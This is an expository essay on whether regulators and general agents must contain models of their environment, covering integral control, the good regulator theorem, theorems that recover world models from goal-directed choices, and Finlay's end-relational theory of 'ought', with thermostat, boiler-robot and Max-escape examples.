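Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and a room loses 100 watts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. Keeping the room at 20 °C takes 1,500 watts. A proportional controller might supply 500 watts for each degree the room is below 20 °C. It can't keep the room at 20 °C, because at that temperature it would supply no heat. The room settles at 17.5 °C, where the controller supplies 1,250 watts and the room loses the same amount.

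An integrator stores the current heating power *u* and keeps adjusting it in proportion to the error:

du/dt = k(20 − T)

Here *T* is the room temperature and *k* is a positive constant. The power stops changing only when *T* is 20 °C, so the room can settle only at that temperature, with *u* at 1,500 watts. If the temperature outside drops to 0 °C, *u* rises to 2,000 watts. The controller needs no data on the weather or the walls. When the error is zero, the equation becomes du/dt = 0, which also describes a constant outdoor temperature. In this sense, the integrator contains a model of the disturbance. Someone who knew how fast the room loses heat could also calculate the outdoor temperature from the stored power.

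Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, note that integral control needs no calibration and that most industrial controllers rely on it. Disturbances that vary are harder to handle. To cancel a regular daily temperature cycle exactly, for example, a controller would need an internal oscillator with a period of exactly 24 hours. Sepulchre and colleagues consider such exact copies of a disturbance unrealistic in practice.

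The original proof covers linear systems whose laws don't change over time, and it concerns controllers that regulate exactly even when the engineer doesn't know precisely how the room behaves. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind a more abstract version:

- The environment (here, the weather) runs on its own, and the controller senses only the thing it controls.
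- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller no longer responds to what it controls.
- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Once the integrator has settled, it satisfies the last two conditions. Its stored power stays constant, and an outdoor temperature of 5 °C occurs only with a room temperature of 20 °C and a power of 1,500 watts.

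Baltieri and colleagues show that the first three assumptions are enough to make the controller a model of the whole system, including itself, in the sense that its states are a simplified version of the system's states and change in step with them. The conclusion that the controller models the environment also requires the fourth assumption, which they find hard to motivate. They also point out that many controllers violate the third. For example, a controller that has to hold a room within a degree or so of its setting despite random draughts must keep responding.

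An on/off thermostat never stops responding either. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) notes that it has no integrator and lets the temperature cycle around the setting rather than holding it there exactly. The internal model principle therefore doesn't imply that an ordinary thermostat contains a model. If the bounds are loose enough, a system can stay within them without a model, at least in this sense of "model".

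### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers the on/off thermostat and every other regulator that fits its framework of deterministic systems changing in discrete steps. In this paper, a system has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would, a definition related to Dennett's intentional stance.

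They represent the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading. The agent then changes state in response to the reading.

In a minimal example, the room warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 °C or below, "mild" at 20 °C, and "warm" at 21 °C or above. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a warm reading turns it off, and a mild reading leaves it as it is. If the thermostat starts on at 19 °C, it and the room cycle through four joint states.

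| Thermostat | Room | Room at next step | Reading | Thermostat at next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | 20 °C | Mild | On |
| On | 20 °C | 21 °C | Warm | Off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | Mild | Off |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | Cold | On |

The observer first chooses a good set, the joint states of agent and environment that count as success. For a thermostat, this set could contain every joint state in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C. Some of these states lead out of the set. For example, if the thermostat is on at 21 °C, the room will be at 22 °C one step later.

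The observer then looks for a regulating set, which is a non-empty collection of joint states, all inside the good set, that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. The four joint states in the table form the only regulating set in this example. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

The observer derives the thermostat's beliefs from the regulating set by listing the temperatures that occur there with each thermostat state. "On" occurs with 19 and 20 °C and "off" with 20 and 21 °C, so the observer interprets a thermostat that is on as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and one that is off as believing that it is at 20 or 21 °C.

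These beliefs change in a reasonable way. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 °C and that the heater was running would expect it to be at 20 or 21 °C next. After a warm reading, they would conclude that it was at 21 °C. The thermostat turns off after this reading, and the belief attributed to it when it is off includes 21 °C as a possibility. After a mild reading, they would conclude that the room was at 20 °C. The thermostat then stays on, and the observer attributes to it the vaguer belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. Virgo and colleagues permit this, since a reasoner may forget details that the task doesn't require.

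To state this generally, take a collection of joint states and let ψ(x) be the set of environment states that occur in it with the agent's state *x*. Treat ψ(x) as the agent's belief in that state. The main lemma is that the system never leaves the collection if and only if these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each reading, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief, the action and the reading leave open. The proof mostly consists of rewriting "every joint state in the collection leads to a joint state in the collection" as "whatever the agent considers possible leads to something it will still consider possible".

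The theorem adds the agent's goal. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states paired with the agent state *x* in the good set. For the thermostat, this is 19 to 21 °C whether it is on or off. An agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs under which its goal is always met, meaning that ψ(x) lies within φ(x) for every *x*. ψ(x) must also be nonempty for at least one *x*, since otherwise contradictory beliefs would pass the test.

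The standard of success is thus one of the theorem's inputs. Virgo and colleagues write that the good set defines what should happen, and that they don't expect it to be a physical property of the system. An engineer might take the good set from a robot's specification, and a biologist might base it on a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history.

If the observer changes the good set, the beliefs can change even though the thermostat doesn't. Suppose 18 to 22 °C counts as success and the observer uses the largest regulating set. When the thermostat is on, it now "believes" only that the room is between 18 and 21 °C. If only 20 °C counts as success, there is no regulating set, and the same thermostat isn't a good regulator.

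The attributed beliefs therefore can't ground the standard, because they come from the regulating set, and the observer needs the standard to choose that set. The observer could instead first pick a set of joint states that the system never leaves, then define success as staying in it. But a system that starts in that set would succeed automatically, much as it would if every attractor counted as a goal.

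### Machines without models

Some machines seem to show that regulation doesn't require a model. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a simple vehicle with two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle steers towards the lamp. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that connected sensing to movement through layers of simple behaviours, which let them wander around and avoid obstacles without a central map.

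Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that examples such as Braitenberg's seem to contradict Conant and Ashby. They reply that, in their sense of the term, such machines do have models, but these may be trivial. The extreme case is a doorstop. It has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it, that the door is in one of the states in the regulating set, can never change. The theorem allows this interpretation, but Virgo and colleagues say it isn't necessarily a good idea to take it seriously.

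They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and gradually rules out suspects. The beliefs attributed to the detective change with the evidence, and we would expect them to reflect what the detective really knows. Many systems, including those that artificial life researchers study, fall in between. Braitenberg's vehicle, for example, responds to where the light is now but keeps no record of where it was.

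If a model has to be useful for prediction, a trivial model doesn't count as one. The doorstop's state is the same whatever the door does, so it carries no information about the door, and any prediction about the door has to come from what the observer already knows. The two-state thermostat barely qualifies as a model. Over a full cycle, the room is at 19 °C a quarter of the time, at 20 °C half the time and at 21 °C a quarter of the time, which is an uncertainty of 1.5 bits. Knowing whether the thermostat is on or off leaves two equally likely temperatures, or one bit of uncertainty, so the thermostat's state carries half a bit of information about the room.

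The reply saves the theorem but loses what made Conant and Ashby's claim interesting, because a result that applies to doorstops gives no reason to expect a useful model inside a brain or a robot. Virgo and colleagues accept much of this, since they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer has to start by building a model.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a different objection. It grants that every good regulator, even a thermostat, contains a model, but denies that Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem shows the model to be of the right kind. According to the theories it draws on, genuine agency and normativity require a model that anticipates events and is part of a living metabolism. The paper concedes more than it needs to, because Conant and Ashby proved less than it grants. Its objection would still apply to a stronger theorem, because showing that a regulator contains a model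 doesn't show that anything matters to the regulator.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini offers a version that requires neither perfect regulation nor an observer's choice of beliefs. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given record. Suppose we log a room's temperature once with the thermostat working and once with it disconnected. If the first log has lower complexity, the thermostat is a good regulator in Ruffini's sense, and the difference, Δ, measures how good it is. A very short program can print the log of a room that cycles between 19 and 21 °C, but an unheated room's temperature follows the weather, so its log takes a longer program.

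On this account, a regulator contains a model of the world if a joint description of the two is shorter than two separate descriptions. Let *m* be the number of bits that the joint description saves. Ruffini proves that, given the log, the probability *P* that a particular world and regulator produced it satisfies

P ≤ C · 2^(m − Δ)

where *C* is a constant. Each bit by which *m* falls short of Δ halves this upper limit. If the thermostat simplifies the log by 30 bits but shares only 10 bits with the world, the limit is *C* divided by about a million.

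The theorem applies to a single run and doesn't assume linear systems or exact regulation. Under it, the on/off thermostat can also count as containing a little information about the world, such as the fact that heating raises the temperature. However, the theorem assumes that shorter programs are more probable. Researchers also can't compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they have to estimate it with file compressors such as gzip.

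The theorem also doesn't show that good regulators probably contain models. Its limit applies to one combination of world and regulator at a time. Ruffini infers that combinations with little shared information are also improbable when taken together, but this doesn't follow from the limit alone, since many improbable combinations can have a high total probability.

Simplicity has the same weakness as entropy as a criterion of success. A log that reads 177 °C all day is about as easy to compress as one that reads 20 °C. Ruffini suggests measuring the complexity of the error, weighted according to the task, but someone then has to choose the task and the reference temperature. Even then, a large constant error is about as compressible as no error.

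## Whether achieving many goals requires a predictive model

An ordinary thermostat has one task, for which a fixed rule is enough. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must contain if it can achieve many different goals in the same environment. They prove that an observer who gives such an agent the right goals can infer from its choices how likely each action is to have each effect. This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because the recovered model predicts how the environment will change. However, it leaves open whether the agent itself uses the information that the observer recovers.

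### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities make up the transition function and stay the same over time. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. In this paper, a world model is an approximation of the transition function with a bounded error.

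Suppose a robot looks after an old boiler. Whenever the robot presses the ignition, the boiler lights with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays off. That 0.3 is one entry in the transition function.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine several of these in sequence or as alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

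The agent receives a goal as an input. Its policy, the rule that selects its next action, can depend on that goal and on everything that has happened so far. The failure rate *d* limits how far the agent may fall short of the best policy:

chance of achieving the goal ≥ (1 − d) × best achievable chance

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *d* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time, and an agent with *d* = 0.9 at least 8% of the time. The same *d* must hold for every goal up to depth *n*. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, but they don't require the agent to have consistent preferences or to have learned in any particular way.

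### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the robot's goal is to do one of two things:

- step left, then make ten attempts to light the boiler, of which at most *k* succeed
- step right, then make ten attempts to light the boiler, of which more than *k* succeed

The robot's first step commits it to one of these alternatives. After that it can only keep returning to the boiler and pressing the ignition, so its chance of success depends on whether it chose the more probable one.

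| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A robot that always does as well as the best policy steps right when *k* is 2 or less and left when *k* is 3 or more. An observer who raises *k* by 1 at a time will see the robot switch at 3, and 3 divided by 10 gives the correct probability, 0.3. In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of attempts multiplied by the probability.

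A robot with *d* = 0.5 may choose any alternative that is at least half as probable as the other. It may therefore choose either one when *k* is 2 or 3, so the observer may first see it step left when *k* is 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts give a more precise estimate, because the proportion of successes varies less over a long run. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, the observer recovers the whole transition function from the agent's first moves alone.

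### How accurate the model has to be

Let *P* be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues' first theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting back to the boiler and one for the outcome, and the first step adds another. A goal with 50 attempts therefore has depth 101. For *P* = 0.5, the bound gives these values:

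| Depth n | Attempts | Failure rate d | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.022 |

The last row is surprising because even an agent that achieves very long goals only a tenth as often as the best policy must encode the probability to within about two percentage points.

A failure rate of 0.9 is much stricter at this depth than it sounds, because an error of three percentage points is enough to break the limit. Suppose the boiler really lights half the time, but the robot acts as if the probability were 0.53. In 5,000 attempts, the boiler will light about 2,500 times. If *k* is 2,600, the robot will bet on more than 2,600 successes. That bet wins about 0.2% of the time, while the other bet would almost always win.

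Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a more general result about deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. Unless such a policy is optimal, for any failure rate below 1, it exceeds that rate at some depth. They conclude that we should expect real agents to be competent only in parts of their environment, so they test an agent on one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions where the agent had passed the test, and it reached both by nearly optimal routes. When they put a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The test can show where an agent's model is accurate, but it requires the true probability of the transition, or a good estimate of it, for comparison.

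The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. For *P* = 0.01, *n* = 101 and *d* = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.015, which is more than the probability, so the bound doesn't rule out a robot that treats a 1% chance of a gas leak as zero.

### Goals that are one step away

Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, an observer can't recover any bound on any transition probability from the agent's policy.

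To see why, suppose the boiler lights with the same probability whatever the robot does. Every choice is then optimal, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so an observer can't tell from the robot's choices which it is. If the robot's goal is a lit boiler and it presses the ignition instead of waiting, the observer can still infer that pressing works at least as well as waiting, but not how likely either is to light the boiler.

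An environment with 20 states has over a million sets of states, and "be in one of these states at the next step" is a different goal for each set. An agent could be optimal for all of these goals without its policy determining any transition probability. Achieving many goals therefore does not require a model in this sense unless the goals also extend over several steps.

### Recovering a model in practice

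Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the method recovered the transition probabilities from answers to questions about goals of depth 10, with a mean error of 0.171. With 10,000 steps and goals of depth 600, the mean error was 0.031.

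The agents failed completely at some goals at every level of experience, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still worked well on average, which suggests that the theorem's assumptions are stricter than necessary.

Richens and colleagues built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment tests whether questions about goals can recover a model that is known to be there. It can't show that competence produces a model. Deeper questions reduced the mean error from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps of experience, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500. Deeper questions reveal an agent's own estimate more precisely but can't correct it, and the estimate is probably poor after 500 steps because the agent has had only about five tries at each combination of state and action.

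### Randomised agents and hidden states

An agent might seem able to avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that this works only up to a point. An agent that tosses a fair coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The observer looks for the point at which the agent begins to favour the other alternative, and the error is at most

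√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d) )

and *m* is the number of attempts. For *P* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this gives about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the depth grows.

Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent sees only imperfect signs of the state, and even when every state looks the same. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals are still about the true states and have no time limit. An agent can wander at random until it happens to press the ignition in the right place, and may achieve the goal without ever knowing it. It needs knowledge only for its first choice. If the goals were about what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, and nobody could recover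 them from it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Another of Cifuentes's theorems needs only much simpler goals. The original proof uses goals such as "at most 20 successes in 50 attempts", which a huge number of sequences satisfy. Cifuentes replaces these with a choice between two sequences, such as three successes in a row or eight failures in a row. For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

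Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, concludes more about what happens inside an agent when some states are hidden. Nayebi's agents bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions, and only need to do well on average. Suppose the boiler looks the same whether the gas valve is open or shut, but lights 90% of the time when the valve is open and 10% of the time when it is shut. The robot saw the valve earlier. If its memory doesn't record the valve's position, it must make the same bet in both cases, so it will win half of its bets when it could have won 90%. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore remember whether the valve is open.

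An agent can forget differences that don't matter for its later choices, as in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem. An agent that only has to say whether an outcome is more likely than not also might not encode an exact probability. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the probability by asking the agent to choose between the outcome and lotteries with various known chances of winning.

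### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues point out that they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, similarly notes that a companion theorem on agents that adapt to changed environments leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model. The conference proceedings list the 2025 paper under a different title, as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is a better word than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model.

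*What environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum from look-up tables, which have their whole policy loaded in advance, to idealised agents that model their environment and adapt. The experiment's environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a look-up table with 50 first moves for each would need 100,000 entries, plus a short list of routes between states. An agent that followed this table could do everything the proof requires for goals with 50 attempts, because the proof relies on only a small family of goals. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the table.

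Now suppose someone repairs the boiler so that it lights every time. If the robot plans with a stored probability, an engineer could correct its choices for every goal that involves the boiler by changing that number from 0.3 to 1, whereas in the table the engineer would have to rewrite each relevant entry separately. This suggests that we can test whether an agent uses a model by changing one internal state and checking whether its choices across many goals change as they should if the world had changed correspondingly. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks already run experiments of this kind. Richens and colleagues worry that using such a test to show that an agent has a model is circular, because the test assumes that the agent adapts as if it had a causal model. The objection is weaker when the test is used to find out whether the agent uses the model, since the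 agent can fail the test, as the table does.

Whether the table contains a model depends on how "model" is defined. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that "world model" is still loosely defined, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. If a model is any structure from which someone can predict features of something else, the table is a model of the boiler, but only for an observer who knows how to extract the probabilities. The robot that follows the table predicts nothing. The information in the table must have come either from an engineer who knew the probabilities or from a long process of trial and error.

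A table that covered every goal up to depth 101 would be impossibly large. Just fifty attempts can produce 2⁵⁰ sequences of successes and failures, more than a thousand trillion, and each set of these sequences can be a different goal. An agent that handles the whole range of goals almost certainly computes its choices from something more compact. This argument from size is a good reason to expect general agents to use models, but it isn't part of the theorem.

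Agents that weren't designed to have a predictive model also provide evidence that achieving many goals requires one, though they also show that an agent can achieve a goal without one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) studies agents that learn only how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. One goal may not be enough to recover a model from these values. In a maze, for example, two places that are equally far from the goal have the same value, so the values can't be used to tell which of them an action leads to. With enough different goals, only one transition function is consistent with the values.

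Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated robot arm to only four target positions, and recovered an accurate model of the arm from the agents' values. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were nearly optimal at making the arm reach particular speeds, a kind of goal the original agents had never had. Across agents, the rank correlation between performance and the accuracy of the recovered model was 0.98. The original agents therefore encoded the knowledge needed to achieve the new goals, but the researchers had to extract it and train new policies to use it.

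The method requires access to the agents' choices and values, and to the rewards. The values are already predictions about reward, so the result shows that enough such predictions amount to a model of how the arm moves.

### The goals come first

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two better-known procedures. Planning starts from a model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a model and infers the goal. Their method starts from a policy and a goal and recovers the model. Levine notes that recovering both the goal and the model from behaviour requires further assumptions.

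The recovered model is right only if the observer already knows what counts as success for the robot. In the boiler example, suppose the robot first steps left when *k* is 3. If it is counting the times the boiler lights, as the observer assumes, it is acting as if the boiler lights 30% of the time. But if it is counting the times the boiler stays off, it is acting as if the boiler stays off 30% of the time and lights 70% of the time.

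This limits what the theorem can contribute to an account of norms. The failure rate is undefined until someone specifies the goals. Like the model of a room's heat loss, the recovered model can be used to pursue opposite goals, and an agent covered by the theorem has to be competent at both. We can therefore infer less about what an agent should be doing from its model when the agent is more general.

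Once someone has supplied an end, the transition probabilities determine how likely each course of action is to achieve it. If the end is a warm room by eight, a model of the boiler is enough to work out whether the robot should start pressing the ignition at seven or half past seven.

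## "Ought" as a claim about what is probable given an end

The philosopher Stephen Finlay thinks that facts of this kind give the whole meaning of "ought". Under his account in *Oughts and Ends* (2009), "the robot ought to start at seven" means roughly that starting at seven is the most likely course, given that the room is warm by eight. He calls this the end-relational theory and applies it to every normative use of the word, including moral ones. If the theory is correct, an agent doesn't have to predict anything for there to be facts about what ought to happen. Those facts are facts about probability, provided that probability isn't itself a matter of what people ought to believe.

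### One meaning for forecasts and advice

Finlay starts with the predictive "ought", as in "It ought to rain tomorrow". On Finlay's analysis, this sentence is true if, given certain circumstances, rain is more likely than any relevant alternative. The speaker doesn't have to expect rain. Someone who believes a private revelation that it won't rain can consistently say "It ought to rain today, but it won't", because the circumstances behind the "ought", such as the clouds and the season, don't include the revelation.

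"Must" and "may" also have ordinary uses that aren't normative. Philosophers explain these uses with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Finlay proposes that putting "in order that *e*" in front of any of these words adds the end *e* to the circumstances C and changes nothing else.

| | Ordinary use | After "in order that *e*" |
|---|---|---|
| It must be that *p* | *p* holds in every possible world where C obtains | *p* holds in every possible world where C obtains and *e* comes about |
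| It ought to be that *p* | Given C, *p* is more likely than any relevant alternative | Given C and *e*, *p* is more likely than any relevant alternative |
| It may be that *p* | *p* holds in at least one possible world where C obtains | *p* holds in at least one possible world where C obtains and *e* comes about |

One of Finlay's examples is "In order to earn money, you must have a job". This is an ordinary claim of necessity, meaning that you have a job in every possible world where the circumstances hold and you earn money. It also works as advice, and it isn't false just because you are unemployed. Finlay concludes that the "must" of advice is the ordinary "must" with an end added to the circumstances, and that "ought" works the same way.

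The main argument for the theory is its economy. Many philosophers believe that "ought" has one meaning in forecasts and another in advice, but Finlay explains both uses with a single meaning. The definitions also put "must", "ought" and "may" in the right order of strength. If you must do something to achieve an end, you ought to do it, and if you ought to do it, you may, but neither inference works in reverse. In a later paper, *‘Ought’*, Finlay analyses "ought" in terms of "most", which places it between the "all" of "must" and the "some" of "may".

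The end doesn't have to be anybody's goal. In Finlay's main example, the police are trying to arrest a man called Max. "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" can be true even if Max wants the police to catch him. Finlay therefore prefers "in order that" to the more familiar "if you want", which can name something other than the end. In "If you want to smoke a cigarette, you ought to chew gum", the end isn't smoking, since chewing gum doesn't help bring that about.

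The definitions also make some strange claims true. One is "In order that Max evades arrest, two plus two must equal four", which holds because two plus two equals four in every possible world. Finlay accepts that such claims are odd but denies that they are false. They sound odd because we expect a speaker who uses "must" in this way to mention something the end depends on, and Max's escape does not depend on arithmetic.

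### Max's escape

Suppose that Max has a 60% chance of escaping if he mingles with the crowd and a 30% chance if he slips out the back door. If escape is all that matters, he ought to mingle. Finlay's definition compares the probabilities of each means given the end, which here are the probability that Max mingled, given that he escaped, and the probability that he used the back door, given that he escaped. The more obvious way to conclude that he ought to mingle is to compare the 60% and 30% figures, which are the probabilities of the end given each means.

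By Bayes' rule,

P(mingled | escaped) = P(escaped | mingled) × P(mingled) / P(escaped)

so the answer depends partly on how likely Max was to mingle in the first place.

| | Chance that he chooses it | Chance that it works | Chance of both | Probability given escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, choices equally likely | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Back door, choices equally likely | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
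| Crowd, Max prefers the back door | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Back door, Max prefers the back door | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

If Max is equally likely to choose either option, the probability that he mingled, given that he escaped, is 2/3, so the definition correctly implies that he ought to mingle. But suppose Max hates crowds and is 90% likely to choose the back door. The probability that he mingled, given that he escaped, then falls to about 0.18, and the definition implies that he ought to use the back door. This must be wrong, because hating crowds doesn't make the back door any safer.

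Finlay solves this by leaving Max's inclinations out of the circumstances. Someone who advises Max wants to know which option would work, not which one he will probably choose, and so treats the decision as open. Each option therefore starts with the same probability. Evers (2010), in *The End-Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons*, points out that this needn't involve a false assumption about Max, since the description of the circumstances can leave out his character. Whether Max should take his own likely future choices into account is a separate question.

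When the options start out equally likely, the means that is most probable given the end is also the means that makes the end most probable. One reason not to define "ought" by the second, simpler comparison is that reversing Finlay's definition fails. "Max ought to mingle" would then mean that, given that he mingles, he is more likely to escape than to be caught. If mingling worked 40% of the time and the back door 20%, that claim would be false, even though mingling would still be his best option. On Finlay's definition, the probability that he mingles, given that he escapes, is again 2/3, so he ought to mingle.

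Comparing 40% directly with 20% would also give the right answer, but "ought" would then no longer mean what it means in forecasts. "It ought to rain" compares several outcomes under one set of circumstances, whereas the direct comparison concerns one outcome under several sets of circumstances. Evers still finds Finlay's direction counterintuitive, and notes that two claims can be true in exactly the same cases but differ in content. This is a fair objection to a theory of what speakers mean, but it matters less for grounding normativity, since both comparisons involve only probabilities.

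Evers also raises a problem about means that are hard to carry out. Suppose Max would have a 90% chance of escaping if he crossed the rooftops, but only 10% of people who try to reach the roof succeed. An attempt to escape by the roof then has a 9% chance of success, compared with 60% for an attempt through the crowd. If Max is equally likely to try either and he escapes, he more likely did so by mingling with the crowd, even though crossing the rooftops is the more effective means.

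Finlay replied that the circumstances should make it equally likely that Max carries out each means, not just that he attempts it. But if we likewise assume that winning the lottery is about as likely as anything else you might do, "You ought to win the lottery" is true relative to the end of becoming rich. Evers suggests that we could keep the real odds and accept that the sentence is false, even if you ought to try to win. That seems better for Max too. He can decide to head for the roof, but that gives him only a 9% chance of escaping, so he ought to mingle.

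### Costs, beliefs and reasoning ability

The surest way for Max to evade arrest might be to shoot himself, but nobody would conclude that he ought to. Finlay replies that the speaker's real end is probably that Max evades arrest unharmed, and that the context may also exclude suicide from the relevant alternatives. He doesn't think this brings a norm back into the definition, because relevance to the conversation is a fact about what interests the speakers.

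Sometimes, however, people really do judge an action by several ends at once. Decision theory has a standard way of doing this. An agent should choose the act *a* with the highest expected value,

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and V(*o*) is the value of each. Suppose Max is carrying a bag of money that he would have to drop in the crowd but could take through the back door. He values escape with the bag at 250, escape without it at 100, and arrest at 0. Mingling has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60, and the back door 0.3 × 250 = 75. So Max should take the back door, although in order to evade arrest he ought to mingle.

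The two definitions agree when only one end has any value. If escape is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the expected value of each option is the probability that it leads to escape. Decision theory doesn't need to assume that Max's options are equally likely, because it starts from the acts and predicts their outcomes. But it requires a number for the value of every outcome, whereas Finlay's definition requires only an end. Finlay suggests treating decision-theoretic advice as a special case in which the end is to maximise expected value.

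Both definitions also depend on whose information counts. If Max doesn't know that a plain-clothes officer is waiting in the crowd, he ought to mingle relative to what he believes but not relative to the actual situation. Finlay thinks this may explain the difference between a subjective and an objective "ought". The word means the same thing in both, but it is relative to different circumstances.

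Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, thinks that "should" also depends on the reasoner's limits. As a rough first model, what you should do depends on your goals and beliefs, since your beliefs are all you have to go on. But the laws of probability don't tell a limited reasoner how to think. If Max has five seconds to choose an exit, he can't work out the expected value of every route through the building. He needs advice he can follow in that time, such as to go where most people are going.

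Demski adds that we can be uncertain about our goals, our beliefs and the correct way to combine them. Whenever someone claims to have listed everything that "should" depends on, we can reasonably doubt how to use the list. Demski therefore thinks that nothing finally settles what human values are in the normative sense, and that there is only a process of revising our views, including our views about what makes a revision legitimate.

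Finlay could treat many of these doubts as further questions about ends. The answer to "Which method of choosing ought Max to use, in order to escape, given that he has five seconds?" depends on probabilities. But Max can't use the end-relational theory to choose an end when he doubts his ends, and that is the kind of uncertainty Demski most wants to leave open.

### Ends that nobody ought to pursue

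Suppose that if Max is trying to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd, and that he is trying to evade arrest. It seems to follow that he ought to mingle, but perhaps he is guilty and ought to surrender. Silk's *Why ‘Ought’ Detaches* gives the example of someone who wants to torture innocent people as medieval torturers did. It may be true that if you want to do this, you ought to use thumbscrews, but wanting to do it doesn't imply that you ought to use them. Philosophers call this the detaching problem.

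Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, respond that the conditional is true only if the agent ought to have the end. Others, such as John Broome, apply the "ought" to the whole conditional, so that you ought to make it the case that if you intend the end, you take the means. You can then comply by giving up the end. A weaker proposal is that wanting the end gives you only some reason to take the means. Finlay objects that these proposals all change what the original sentence seems to mean. Someone can agree that Max ought to surrender and still ask what he ought to do in order to evade arrest, and the question has a true answer.

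On Finlay's theory, the answer doesn't detach because it is a conditional probability. A 79-year-old smoker in excellent health may be unlikely to reach 80 given only that she smokes, but very likely to given her age and health. Both conditions are true of her, but we can't drop them and conclude that she is both likely and unlikely to reach 80. In the same way, Max ought to mingle given that he escapes, and ought to surrender given that he fulfils his moral obligations. The first condition is that Max escapes, not that he wants to, so if we learn that he did escape, we can conclude only that he probably mingled.

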